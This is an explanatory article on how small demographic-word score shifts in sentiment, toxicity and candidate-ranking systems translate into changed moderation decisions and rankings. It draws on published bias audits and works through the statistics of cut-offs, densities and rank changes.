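# When small score shifts from demographic words cause harm in content moderation, ranking and selection

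## What is a score shift from a demographic word, and how small is it?

TextBlob, a free software library, rates the sentiment of English text on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). It assigns 0.00 to the sentence "My neighbour is a tall person" and −0.50 to "My neighbour is a blind person". *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023), a study of how disability words affect such software, includes this pair. The second sentence expresses no worse opinion of the neighbour than the first, yet changing one adjective lowers the score by a quarter of the scale.

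Scoring systems of this kind turn a text into a number. Sentiment systems estimate how positive or negative a text is, toxicity systems how abusive it is, and screening systems how well an applicant fits a job. Website operators and employers then act on the number, for instance by hiding a comment or inviting an applicant to an interview. A word swap test shows whether the number depends on whom the text mentions. The tester writes pairs of texts that are identical except for a demographic word or name (one that marks gender, race, religion, disability or another group) and runs both versions through the system. The average difference is the score shift, δ:

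δ = (1/n) × Σ [ f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ) ]

Here f(aᵢ) and f(bᵢ) are the scores of the two versions of text i, and n is the number of pairs.

Researchers often report δ as a share of the scale, and for gender and race that share is often below 3%. This share is a poor guide to importance because real scores rarely fill the whole scale. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely scores spread in the population the system handles. When scores form a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one σ of the average. Dividing δ by σ gives the standardised shift, δ/σ. If σ is 0.30, a shift of 0.03 is a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average text above 54% of the others. If σ is 0.05, the same shift lifts it above 73%.

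How large a score shift appears depends on what it is divided by. One common effect size for paired tests divides the average shift by the spread of the shifts. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that answer surveys in place of people, explains that a model that moves every respondent's score by the same small amount gets a large effect size, because its shifts hardly vary. The audit therefore also divides the average shift by the spread of scores among 263 human respondents, which makes it comparable with real differences between groups of people.

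Many uses of a score also involve a cut-off, τ, at which the decision changes. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, report a toxicity system that scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a website hides every comment that scores 0.80 or more. It hides the first comment and leaves the second, so changing the name changes the decision. This is called a flip. If the site's rules forbid comments like these, the one about Rihanna is a false negative, a harmful item that was missed. If the rules allow them, the one about Timberlake is a false positive, a harmless item that was flagged.

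### Random error and systematic shift

Two sentences that differ in one word can receive different scores for reasons unrelated to the group that the word marks. The score may depend on how rare the word is, or on the handful of training texts in which it happened to occur. It helps to split the difference for each pair into two parts:

dᵢ = δ + eᵢ

The shift δ is the same for every pair. The error eᵢ varies from pair to pair, sometimes favouring one group and sometimes the other, and averages out to zero. As the number of pairs n grows, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while δ stays the same. A system can therefore produce large differences in single pairs but have almost no shift, or produce small differences that nearly all favour the same group.

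"Random" here means that the direction of the error varies unpredictably from sentence to sentence. Many older systems always give the same text the same score, so their errors are random only in this sense. Language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots, can also give a different answer when the same question is run again.

Random error harms the person whose comment is wrongly removed, but over many texts it burdens both groups about equally, whereas a systematic shift burdens one of them.

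### The 2018 study of 219 systems

The question of what a shift of a few per cent does to people goes back to *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). The paper used systems built for SemEval-2018 Task 1, a research competition on estimating the emotions in tweets. Fifty teams made 219 submissions across five tasks. Four of the tasks were to rate the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness, and the fifth was to rate valence, which is how positive the writer's state of mind is. All scores ran from 0 to 1. Every team also had to run its finished system on a second set of sentences without being told where they came from, and learned the purpose of that set only after the competition.

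The second set was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 short English sentences that the two researchers generated from eleven templates. Seven templates combine a person with an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and produce 8,400 of the sentences. The other four contain no emotion word, as in "I saw my sister in the market", and produce 240. The person is either a noun phrase from a male-female pair, such as "my son" and "my daughter", or one of forty first names. Twenty of the names are common among African Americans and twenty among European Americans, with ten female and ten male names in each group.

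For gender, this yielded 1,584 pairs of scores per submission, most comparing a single female phrase with its male counterpart. For race, there were 144 pairs, each comparing the average score for twenty African American names with the average for twenty European American names in the same sentence.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad then applied a paired t-test to each submission. The test divides the average difference by its own uncertainty:

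t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. With 219 submissions and two tests each, chance alone would produce some 22 "significant" results at the usual 5% level. To prevent this they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A difference counted only if its p-value fell below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

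Most submissions failed even this strict test of equal treatment.

| Task | Submissions | Gender: no significant difference | Higher for female | Higher for male | Race: no significant difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
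| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Depending on the task, roughly 75% to 86% of submitted systems consistently scored one gender higher, and 76% to 92% consistently scored one race higher. The directions follow familiar stereotypes. Most systems rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful and sadder, and those with European American names as more joyful and more positive. The pattern for gender was less uniform. Female phrases tended to raise scores for anger, joy and valence, and male phrases tended to raise scores for fear.

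In the submissions with a significant result, the average differences were at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale. Those for race were smaller than those for gender, partly because the race comparison averages over twenty names on each side, which removes much of the random error that remains when one phrase is compared with another. The largest single difference Kiritchenko and Mohammad report is 0.34. That figure evidently leaves out one last-placed system, which they also dropped from their plots because its differences ranged from −1 to 1.

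The 3% that later readers often quote as the score shift is larger than the actual shift. Kiritchenko and Mohammad calculated two averages for each submission, one over only the pairs in which the female sentence scored higher and one over only those in which it scored lower. In the 18 sadness submissions that favoured female phrases, these averages were 0.023 and 0.016. The shift δ is the first average minus the second, each weighted by its share of the pairs, but the published tables omit those shares. If the female sentence scored higher in three pairs out of four, δ would be 0.75 × 0.023 − 0.25 × 0.016, or about 0.013. The two averages differ much more for race. In the 35 sadness submissions that favoured African American names, they were 0.012 and only 0.002, so the net shift is probably close to 0.012. Across the study, the typical net shift is probably around 1% of the scale.

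The same tables show both random and systematic error. In the 12 sadness submissions with no significant gender difference, single pairs differed by 0.040 in one direction and 0.042 in the other. These differences are larger than in the biased submissions, but they almost cancel out. Most of these systems also did badly on real tweets. Their result is weak evidence that they treat the genders equally, because a large standard deviation of the differences (s in the t-test) can hide a real shift. In a precise system, even a small shift can be significant. With 1,584 pairs, an average difference of about a tenth of s passes the corrected threshold, so if s is 0.03, a shift of 0.003 is enough. Statistical significance in this study means that a shift is consistent, but it is little guide to the shift's size.

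Kiritchenko and Mohammad found larger average differences in sentences without emotion words (the neutral set), where no emotion word also affects the score. Among valence submissions that favoured female phrases, the average difference in the female direction rose from 0.023 on the full set to 0.039 on the neutral set. But the neutral set has only 44 gender pairs, so only a system with a large and steady shift can reach significance on it. Five valence submissions did, compared with 22 on the full set. Across all 36 valence submissions, the average rose less, from 0.020 to 0.025, and for anger it rose only from 0.023 to 0.024.

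To look for causes, the two researchers examined a simple baseline system trained only on the words in the competition's training tweets. It also showed small gender and race differences, so the training data must be one source. But its race differences ran in the opposite direction from those of most submissions, with higher anger, fear and sadness scores for European American names. Other parts of a system, such as word representations learned from large bodies of text, can evidently strengthen, reverse or mask the differences that come from the training tweets.

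Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not claim that the shifts harmed anyone. They wrote that whether the shifts have serious consequences "depends on the particular application", and they left that question to further work. They also pointed out that each of their sentences contains only one demographic word, while a real text may contain several.

### When the word carries meaning

A changed score is not always a fault. Prabhakaran and his co-authors give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which differ in one name but should receive very different sentiment scores, because the names are what the sentences are about. Similarly, the neighbour sentence in the TextBlob example scores 0.85 when "beautiful" replaces "tall", and any sentiment system's score should reflect that change. The adjective "blind" is informative too, but it describes eyesight and should not lower a sentiment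 score.

The test is whether the word changes what the score is supposed to measure. This can depend on the task, since a patient's sex is relevant to diagnosing ovarian cancer but not to deciding whether a broken wrist needs an X-ray. Some questions require different answers for different groups. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses 1,819 questions on occupations, law and affirmative action. The correct answer treats two groups differently in 1,121 of them and equally in the other 698. A model with no score shift would fail the 1,121 questions that require different treatment.

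A score shift is harder to interpret when the new word might legitimately change a comment's meaning, as a politician's name might. Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. Some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. They argue that a trend across a varied collection of sentences still indicates bias, since few of those sentences depend on the person's reputation. This seems right for ordinary first names and phrases like "my aunt", but less certain for words that have a negative sense of their own.

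Shifts from disability words in sentiment tools can be several times larger than the gender and race shifts of 2018. Venkit and colleagues placed disability terms in ten sentence templates and compared the scores with those of the same sentences without any group word. VADER, a tool that works from a list of rated words, scored sentences with clinical terms 0.25 lower on its scale from −1 to +1, or about 12% of the range. Two of the five clinical terms were "depression" and "hearing loss", and the list probably rates "depression" and "loss" as negative wherever they occur, which explains the shift. The lower score is still wrong, because a sentence such as "I have a friend with hearing loss" is not a complaint. The shifts also vary by tool and term, since the same clinical terms left TextBlob's average unchanged, while everyday terms such as "blind" and "deaf" lowered it by 0.21.

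### Word swap tests on language models

Small language models still show shifts of the size found in 2018. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) ran the Equity Evaluation Corpus through four open models with between one and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and asked for an emotional intensity score from 1 to 100. Their figures are averages over all sentences, so they are net shifts. Gender gaps ranged from about 3.3 points in favour of female phrases to 3.5 points in favour of male ones, and race gaps reached 4.3 points.

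The 3.5-point gender gap and the 4.3-point race gap both come from the weakest model, TinyLlama, and are fragile. Nearly all of the race gap, which is for anger, comes from one emotion word, "displeasing", which averaged 80 with European American names and 44 with African American ones. Without that word, the gap falls to about 0.7. The other three models provide stronger evidence of a gender gap, because each rated female phrases higher on all four emotions. The differences were less than 0.6 points in Microsoft's Phi-3.5, 0.5 to 1.6 in Mistral-7B, and 0.9 to 3.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of each gap is chance, because Kumar and colleagues used a setting under which the same prompt can produce a different number each time, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why all twelve gaps go in the same direction.

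Tests on larger models mostly count changed answers instead of measuring shifts in a score, which makes random error a much bigger problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added each of six demographic descriptions to 150 medical exam questions and gave the questions to six models. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the answer to the same question without a description. To judge how many of these changes were due to the demographic content, we need to know how many answers would have changed after any edit at all.

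Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Compared to What?*. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, comparing each targeted edit with paraphrases that altered the same share of the text. None of the gender edits had an effect beyond that of paraphrasing. This is a demanding standard because a paraphrase can alter the meaning a little, and the medical data sets were small, so the tests could have missed a modest gender effect.

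Newer models vary in this way too. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with stereotyped statements. The models changed 10.5% of their answers across three wordings of the same question and 6.3% across three identical calls. In a word swap test on such models, the share of answers that change has to exceed both figures before the result is evidence about gender or race.

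Some shifts do exceed the noise. Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B several thousand short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities) by about 0.5 on average. The direction was consistent and the statistical evidence was very strong. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so the standardised shift was only about 0.03. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did. A shift of 0.5 is still sizeable for a borderline biography, where it lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%, but very few biographies were borderline.

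In other settings, gender and race labels have much less effect than labels for education. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six models released in 2024 and 2025 choose the better of two texts, and swapped invented labels describing who wrote each one. Swapping "male" and "female" changed how often the first text won by between −6 and +4 percentage points, and no model was consistent across factual answers and creative writing. Each condition had 100 pairs of texts, so these shifts amount to a few verdicts. Ethnicity labels had similarly small and mixed effects. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" changed the result by as much as 74 points.

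The clearest systematic effect in recent models concerns hate speech. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models in September 2026 on 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups including women, Muslims and immigrants. In the 325 hateful templates, changing only the group changed the verdict in 0.9% of templates for the most consistent model and 10.5% for the least consistent. Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Random error would have spread the misses across all seven groups.

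## How does a small shift change decisions at a cut-off?

Toxic-bert, a free and widely used moderation model, gives the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a toxicity score of 0.68. If "Muslim" replaces "Christian", the score rises to 0.90. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) uses this pair to demonstrate an online tool with a slider for the cut-off. At 0.70, the tool flags only the sentence about the Muslim man. At 0.60 it would flag both sentences, and at 0.95 neither.

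A changed score therefore changes the decision only if the cut-off lies between the old score and the new one. To see what this means for a whole group, let S be the score that a text receives when it mentions a reference group. A website flags the text if S is at least τ, so the flag rate is P(S ≥ τ), the share of texts at or above the cut-off. Now suppose that the word for another group adds δ to every score. The flag rate becomes P(S + δ ≥ τ), which equals P(S ≥ τ − δ). Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the change:

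P(S ≥ τ − δ) − P(S ≥ τ) = P(τ − δ ≤ S < τ)

The right-hand side is the share of texts that scored at most δ below the cut-off before the shift. Texts above the cut-off are flagged with or without the shift, and texts more than δ below it are not flagged in either case.

This share depends on how crowded the scores are around τ. The density, p(τ), is the share of texts per unit of score at that point. Over a narrow strip the density hardly varies, so the share of texts in the strip is roughly its width times its height:

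change in flag rate ≈ δ × p(τ)

Suppose 5% of a site's comments score between 0.65 and 0.75. The density there is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, so a shift of 0.03 changes the flag rate at a cut-off of 0.70 by about 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. If only 0.2% of comments score in that range, the same shift changes the rate by about 0.06 percentage points. A negative δ works the same way, except that the decisions that change are for texts just above the cut-off.

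*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap between two groups' flag rates, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, equals the smallest average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If a word moves every score in the same direction by the same amount, δ, and no score hits the end of the scale, that distance is δ. A shift of 0.03 therefore produces an average gap of 3 percentage points, with larger gaps at cut-offs where scores are crowded and smaller gaps where they are sparse.

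Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, applied this measure to text written by GPT-2, an early language model. They had it continue a sentence about a friend, 1,000 times with the friend as a baker and 1,000 times as an accountant, and scored the results with Google's sentiment software. The baker texts were more positive. The distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13, which means that the share of texts counted as positive differs by 13 percentage points when averaged over all cut-offs. Huang and colleagues preferred an average because a model's designer may not know which cut-off its users will choose. A moderation team knows its cut-off, so it needs the density of scores at that point.

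Some systems pick the highest-scoring of several labels instead of comparing one score with a cut-off. In these systems, the winning label's lead over the runner-up corresponds to the distance to the cut-off. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, proves that an edit can change the label only if this lead is no larger than the change in the winning label's score plus the largest change in any other label's score. So if no label's score moves by more than 0.03, every item with a lead above 0.06 keeps its label.

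### A worked example with bell-shaped scores

A hypothetical system rates the hostility of posts from −1 to +1. Its scores form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation σ of 0.3. Naming one group instead of another adds δ = 0.03 to the score, so the standardised shift δ/σ is 0.1.

If scores follow a bell curve, 15.9% of posts score above a cut-off of 0.30, which is one standard deviation above the mean. With the shift, the system flags every post that would otherwise have scored above 0.27, which is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. This raises the share of posts flagged to 18.4%. The table repeats the calculation for stricter cut-offs and for a second system whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, which makes the standardised shift 0.3.

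| Cut-off above the mean | Flag rate without shift | With shift, σ = 0.3 | Gap (points) | Ratio | With shift, σ = 0.1 | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 15.9% | 18.4% | 2.5 | 1.16 | 24.2% | 8.3 | 1.53 |
| 2σ | 2.28% | 2.87% | 0.60 | 1.26 | 4.46% | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| 3σ | 0.135% | 0.187% | 0.052 | 1.38 | 0.35% | 0.21 | 2.57 |

The density rule is close to these exact figures when the standardised shift is small. At 1σ in the first system, the density is 0.81, so the rule gives 0.03 × 0.81, or 2.4 percentage points, while the true gap is 2.5. The rule underestimates the gap because the density rises from the cut-off towards the mean. The error grows with a larger standardised shift or a stricter cut-off. At 3σ in the second system, the rule gives 0.13 points instead of 0.21. Using the density at the middle of the strip, δ/2 below the cut-off, removes nearly all of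 this error.

Suppose a site scores a million harmless posts that mention the first group and a million otherwise identical posts that mention the second. With σ at 0.3 and the cut-off at 2σ, it wrongly flags about 28,700 posts in one set and 22,750 in the other. The difference of roughly 6,000 comes from the word for the group. A shift of 0.01 would still produce a difference of about 1,900 posts.

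These figures assume that all the posts are harmless. If some posts break the site's rules, the same upward shift means that the site misses fewer of them. The number of extra false positives depends on how many harmless posts score just below the cut-off, and the number of avoided false negatives depends on how many rule-breaking posts score there. A designer who knows only the combined density of both kinds of post can predict the change in the flag rate, but not how much of it comes from each kind.

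### Absolute gap and ratio

A stricter cut-off reduces the difference between the two flag rates but increases their ratio. In the first system, moving the cut-off from 1σ to 3σ reduces the difference from 2.5 percentage points to 0.05 and raises the ratio from 1.16 to 1.38.

The gap is the share of posts in the strip below the cut-off. The ratio depends on how large that strip is compared with everything above the cut-off:

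relative increase in flag rate ≈ δ × p(τ) / P(S ≥ τ)

As the cut-off moves outwards on a bell curve, the density at the cut-off and the share above it both fall, but the share falls proportionally faster. The density divided by the share is called the hazard rate. With scores measured in units of σ, it is about 1.5 at 1σ, 2.4 at 2σ and 3.3 at 3σ. Multiplying the hazard rate by the standardised shift gives the approximate relative increase in the share above the cut-off. For a standardised shift of 0.1, the increases are about 15%, 24% and 33%, slightly below the exact values in the table.

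The gap is the better guide to how many people the shift affects. Per million harmless posts, the shift causes about 25,400 extra flags at 1σ and about 500 at 3σ. The ratio shows how flagged posts are divided between the groups. If both groups appear in equal numbers of posts, the disadvantaged group supplies 54% of flagged posts at 1σ and 58% at 3σ. In the second system, where scores are less spread out, it supplies 72% at 3σ. A site that reserves its strictest cut-off for its harshest penalty, such as closing an account, would impose that penalty on few people, but disproportionately on one group.

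The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. At 2σ in the first system, the site leaves up 97.7% of one group's posts and 97.1% of the other's. The ratio of these shares is 0.994, which looks nearly equal, but the flag-rate ratio for the same decisions is 1.26.

Whether a stricter cut-off widens the ratio between the flag rates with and without the shift depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the share of posts above the cut-off halves with every 0.1 of score. A shift of 0.03 then multiplies the flag rate by 1.23 wherever the cut-off lies. If the share falls more slowly than that at high scores, as it does when a few posts have extreme scores, the ratio moves towards 1 as the cut-off gets stricter. A site can find out which case applies only by checking its own scores.

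### Scores that pile up at the ends

Toxicity scores rarely form a bell curve. Ghimire ran 10,000 tweets in Standard American English through toxic-bert and found a tall spike in scores near 0. The scores for another 10,000 tweets in African-American English were more spread out, but half were still below about 0.05.

The standard deviation can mislead badly in such cases. In an extreme example, 90% of texts score 0.02 and the other 10% score 0.98, so the mean is 0.116 and the standard deviation is 0.29. A bell curve with that mean and spread would predict that a shift of 0.03 changes the flag rate at a cut-off of 0.50 by 1.7 percentage points. The true change is zero, because no text scores near 0.50. But at a cut-off of 0.04, the same shift raises the flag rate from 10% to 100%.

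Real collections contain some texts with mid-range toxicity scores. *AI Security Literacy* (2026), a proposal for teaching school pupils about AI, analyses RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentences that researchers split in half to test language models. Of the first halves, 35.6% count as toxic at a cut-off of 0.3 and 12.4% at 0.7, while 10.5% score between 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing that 10.5% by the range's width of 0.2 gives an average density of about 0.53, so a shift of 0.03 at a cut-off of 0.50 would change the flag rate by about 1.6 points. The change would probably be smaller on most websites, because the collection draws equally on four bands of toxicity and so contains far more toxic text than they do.

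Scores in the same collection also moved mostly in one direction, though because of retraining rather than a demographic word. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers rescored the collection with a later version of Perspective, a free toxicity scorer that a Google subsidiary will shut down at the end of 2026. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so the number counted as toxic fell by 49%.

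Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective's scores do not correspond to how common or how severe abuse is. Its developers normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic and half not, and researchers picked their own cut-offs, often without reporting them. We cannot tell how a published shift of 0.03 on such a scale would change a site's flag rate without measuring how much of the site's own traffic scores near the cut-off.

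### Scores that come in steps

Language models that give scores as whole numbers use few of the available values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) prompted six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of the ratings were multiples of five, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

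Confidence differs from toxicity or a candidate's fit, but a model's ratings of work by people or other models can cluster too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rated 2,284 answers on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them the top mark. When the scale ran from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the same answers 7.0, although the top mark was 7.2.

With scores like these, the density is zero at most points and very high at a few. Suppose a system rounds its scores to the nearest five and the site removes posts that score at least 75. Any cut-off from 71 to 75 would produce the same decisions, but raising it to 76 would leave up every post scored 75. An upward shift of 3 points before rounding leaves some rounded scores unchanged and raises others by 5 points. Posts with unrounded scores from 69.5 up to 72.5 before the shift would cross the cut-off,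 so the relevant density is just below 72.5, not just below 75.

The same average score shift can change different numbers of decisions at a given cut-off. *Bias Beyond English* (2023), a study of sentiment systems that give whole-number scores from 1 to 5, treats small average shifts as no bias, though it acknowledges that the limit is arbitrary. A shift at that limit could mean that three texts in every hundred jump from 1 to 5, or that twelve in every hundred move by one point. The three large jumps change three decisions at any cut-off, while the twelve small moves can change anywhere from zero to twelve, depending on how many cross the cut-off. Averaged over the four possible cut-offs, both patterns change three decisions, as the result of Jiang and colleagues implies.

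When many ratings are at the top of the scale, the direction of the shift matters. If a decision requires 5 out of 5, 78.9% of the answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues only just pass. A word that lowers the rating by one point would make them fail, while a word that raises it would not change the decision.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models avoided extreme ratings and compressed their scores towards the middle of the scale. Compression reduces the spread of scores (σ), which makes a shift of fixed size more important. But it may also shrink the shift (δ) in the same proportion, leaving the standardised shift (δ/σ) unchanged. Combining a δ from one system with a σ from another is therefore unsafe.

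### Shifts that depend on the starting score

So far δ has been the same for every text, but in many classifiers it varies because of how they compute scores. They add up the evidence in a text to a total that can take any value, then convert the total to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flattens towards both ends. If a name adds 0.4 to the total, a score of 0.50 rises to 0.60, but a score of 0.02 rises only to 0.03 and a score of 0.95 only to 0.97.

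An average over all texts can then understate the shift near the cut-off. If 90% of texts start at 0.02 and 10% at 0.50, the average shift is 0.018, but the texts at 0.50, near a cut-off of 0.55, move by about 0.10. The density rule still works if δ is the average shift among texts that score close to the cut-off. Even when the average shift over all texts is zero, the flag rate can change, because a word may raise high scores and lower low ones.

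Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a system that called a face smiling if it scored at least 0.5. They generated artificial faces and varied one feature at a time, such as makeup, beard or apparent age, while the expression stayed broadly the same. Scores moved more for faces that started near the cut-off, between 0.3 and 0.7, than they did across all faces, and the differences between features were larger too.

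### The 2019 name substitution study

Prabhakaran and colleagues put the names of controversial public figures into real comments, at a time when most word swap tests used invented sentences. They measured how often changing the name flipped the decision at a cut-off, as well as the average shift in score. The comments, each at most 50 words long, were Facebook replies to politicians and other public figures, and posts from Reddit and the fitness forum Fitocracy. The researchers chose the names by how often editors had changed each person's Wikipedia page.

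The toxicity scores did not vary much across names. For a given comment, the standard deviation was about 0.02 on average, and the highest and lowest scores were 0.10 to 0.12 apart. A sentiment model's scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.08, though its scale from −1 to +1 is twice as long.

The effect on labels looked much larger. At each cut-off, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared A, the set of comments that the model labelled toxic with the original pronoun, with B, the set it labelled toxic with a name inserted. They used the Jaccard distance:

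J = 1 − (comments in both A and B) / (comments in A or B or both)

The distance runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. Its average over the names ranged from about 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the cut-off. Prabhakaran and colleagues took this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of comments labelled toxic could change label.

A deviation of 0.02 can produce such a figure because the calculation ignores every comment that stays below the cut-off in both versions. Suppose the model labels 50 of 1,000 comments toxic, and a name moves five of them below the cut-off and five others above it. Then J is 1 − 45/55, or 0.18, although only 1% of all comments flipped. This probably also explains why J remained large at strict cut-offs even though comments with higher starting scores tended to change less (the correlation was −0.48). Few comments score above a strict cut-off, so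 each flip changes J more.

J counts comments that gain the toxic label as well as those that lose it, so it is also too simple to say that 10% to 40% of toxic comments could flip. If equal numbers gain and lose the label, a distance of 0.10 means that about 5% of the comments originally labelled toxic lose it, and a distance of 0.40 means that 25% do.

J counts flips in both directions, so it cannot measure disparity between groups. Suppose the model labels 100 comments toxic when they contain the pronoun. Replacing the pronoun with one name removes 20 of these labels and adds 20 to other comments, so J is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33, and the flag rate is unchanged. Replacing it with another name removes none and adds 50, so J is 1 − 100/150, again 0.33, but the flag rate rises by half.

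The density rule explains why total flips and disparity come apart. If each text's change dᵢ again combines the shift δ with random error, and the changes are unrelated to the starting scores, then:

flips up − flips down ≈ p(τ) × δ

flips up + flips down ≈ p(τ) × average size of dᵢ, ignoring its sign

Suppose the density at the cut-off is 0.5, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the systematic shift δ is 0.01. Out of 10,000 comments, about 88 flip up and 38 flip down, for a total of 126 flips and a net increase of 50 flagged comments. If δ is zero, about 60 flip each way, for a total of 120, so removing the systematic shift reduces total flips by only 5%.

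The 2019 study also compared each name with a pronoun, then averaged over the names of individual politicians, actors, musicians and athletes. A test of disparity would instead compare names typical of one group with names typical of another, and would treat upward and downward score shifts separately. For their smile detector, Denton and colleagues counted changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" separately from changes the other way.

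## How does a small shift change a ranking?

Shops, search engines and job sites often sort items by score and show the whole list. An item's place depends on the other items' scores as well as its own. A shift of δ in an item's favour moves it above another only if it would otherwise have tied or trailed by less than δ, so the effect of the shift depends on the gaps between scores.

### Gaps between neighbouring scores

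If 1,000 items have scores that run evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.001 apart, and adding 0.03 to one item's score moves it up about 30 places. Among 100 items the same shift is worth about three places. Among ten, neighbours are 0.1 apart, so the item usually stays where it is. These figures follow from the density rule for cut-offs, with the item's own score s in place of the cut-off:

places gained ≈ N × δ × p(s)

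Here N is the number of items and p(s) is the density of scores just above s.

A demographic word usually affects many items at once. If 500 of the 1,000 items gain 0.03, they keep their order among themselves, and each passes only about 15 items from the other group. The items in the other group each fall about 15 places, so two items that would have tied, one from each group, still end up about 30 places apart.

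When scores form a bell curve, the same shift moves an item many more places in the middle of the list than at the top. In a list of 1,000 items, raising an average item's score by 0.1 standard deviations (σ) moves it up about 40 places, from 500th to 460th. The same increase moves an item 2σ above the mean up about five places, from 23rd to 18th, and an item 3σ above the mean usually keeps its rank. Gaps at the top also shrink more slowly as the pool grows. When a pool grows from 10 items to 50, the typical gap between neighbours in the middle falls from about 0.25σ to 0.05σ, but the gap between first and second place falls only from about 0.54σ to 0.39σ. A runner-up that gains 0.1σ overtakes the leader in about 15% of pools of 10 and 20% of pools of 50.

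*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) reports a simulation in which changing names moved candidates more places in larger pools. Kong ranked pools of invented candidate profiles with ColBERTv2, a search model that scores how well a document matches a query, then replaced the name in every profile and ranked them again. The average candidate moved 0.81 places in pools of 10, 1.60 in pools of 20 and 4.15 in pools of 50, or about 8% of the pool each time. The top candidate changed in 17%, 25% and 45.5% of trials, respectively.

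Each of Kong's swaps replaced a name typical of one racial group with a name typical of another, but we cannot tell from the simulation whether either group gains. All the candidates in a pool had the same name, so an equal shift in every profile's score would not have changed the order. The changes in rank come entirely from the part of the shift that varies between profiles, the error eᵢ.

### Random pairs and equal pairs

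The effect of a shift on a whole ranking can be summarised by drawing one item at random from each group and asking how often the favoured group's item ranks higher. Suppose both groups' scores form bell curves with the same σ, and the averages differ only by δ. The difference between the two scores then also follows a bell curve, with mean δ. Its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. Therefore:

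P(favoured item ranks higher) = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

If scores follow a bell curve, the favoured item wins 52.8% of random pairs at a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and 58.4% at 0.3. The rank-biserial correlations, the share of pairs won minus the share lost, are 0.056 and 0.168.

The effect looks small across random pairs because most of their scores are far apart. Two scores from the same normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, more than ten times a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. But when two items are otherwise equal, a consistent shift of any size ranks the favoured item first every time, whether δ is 0.03 or 0.0003.

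Random error weakens this result. If the score difference between the two versions of a text varies around δ with a standard deviation of s, the favoured version scores higher in a share Φ(δ/s) of comparisons. With s at 0.03, that share is 63% for a shift of 0.01 and 84% for a shift of 0.03.

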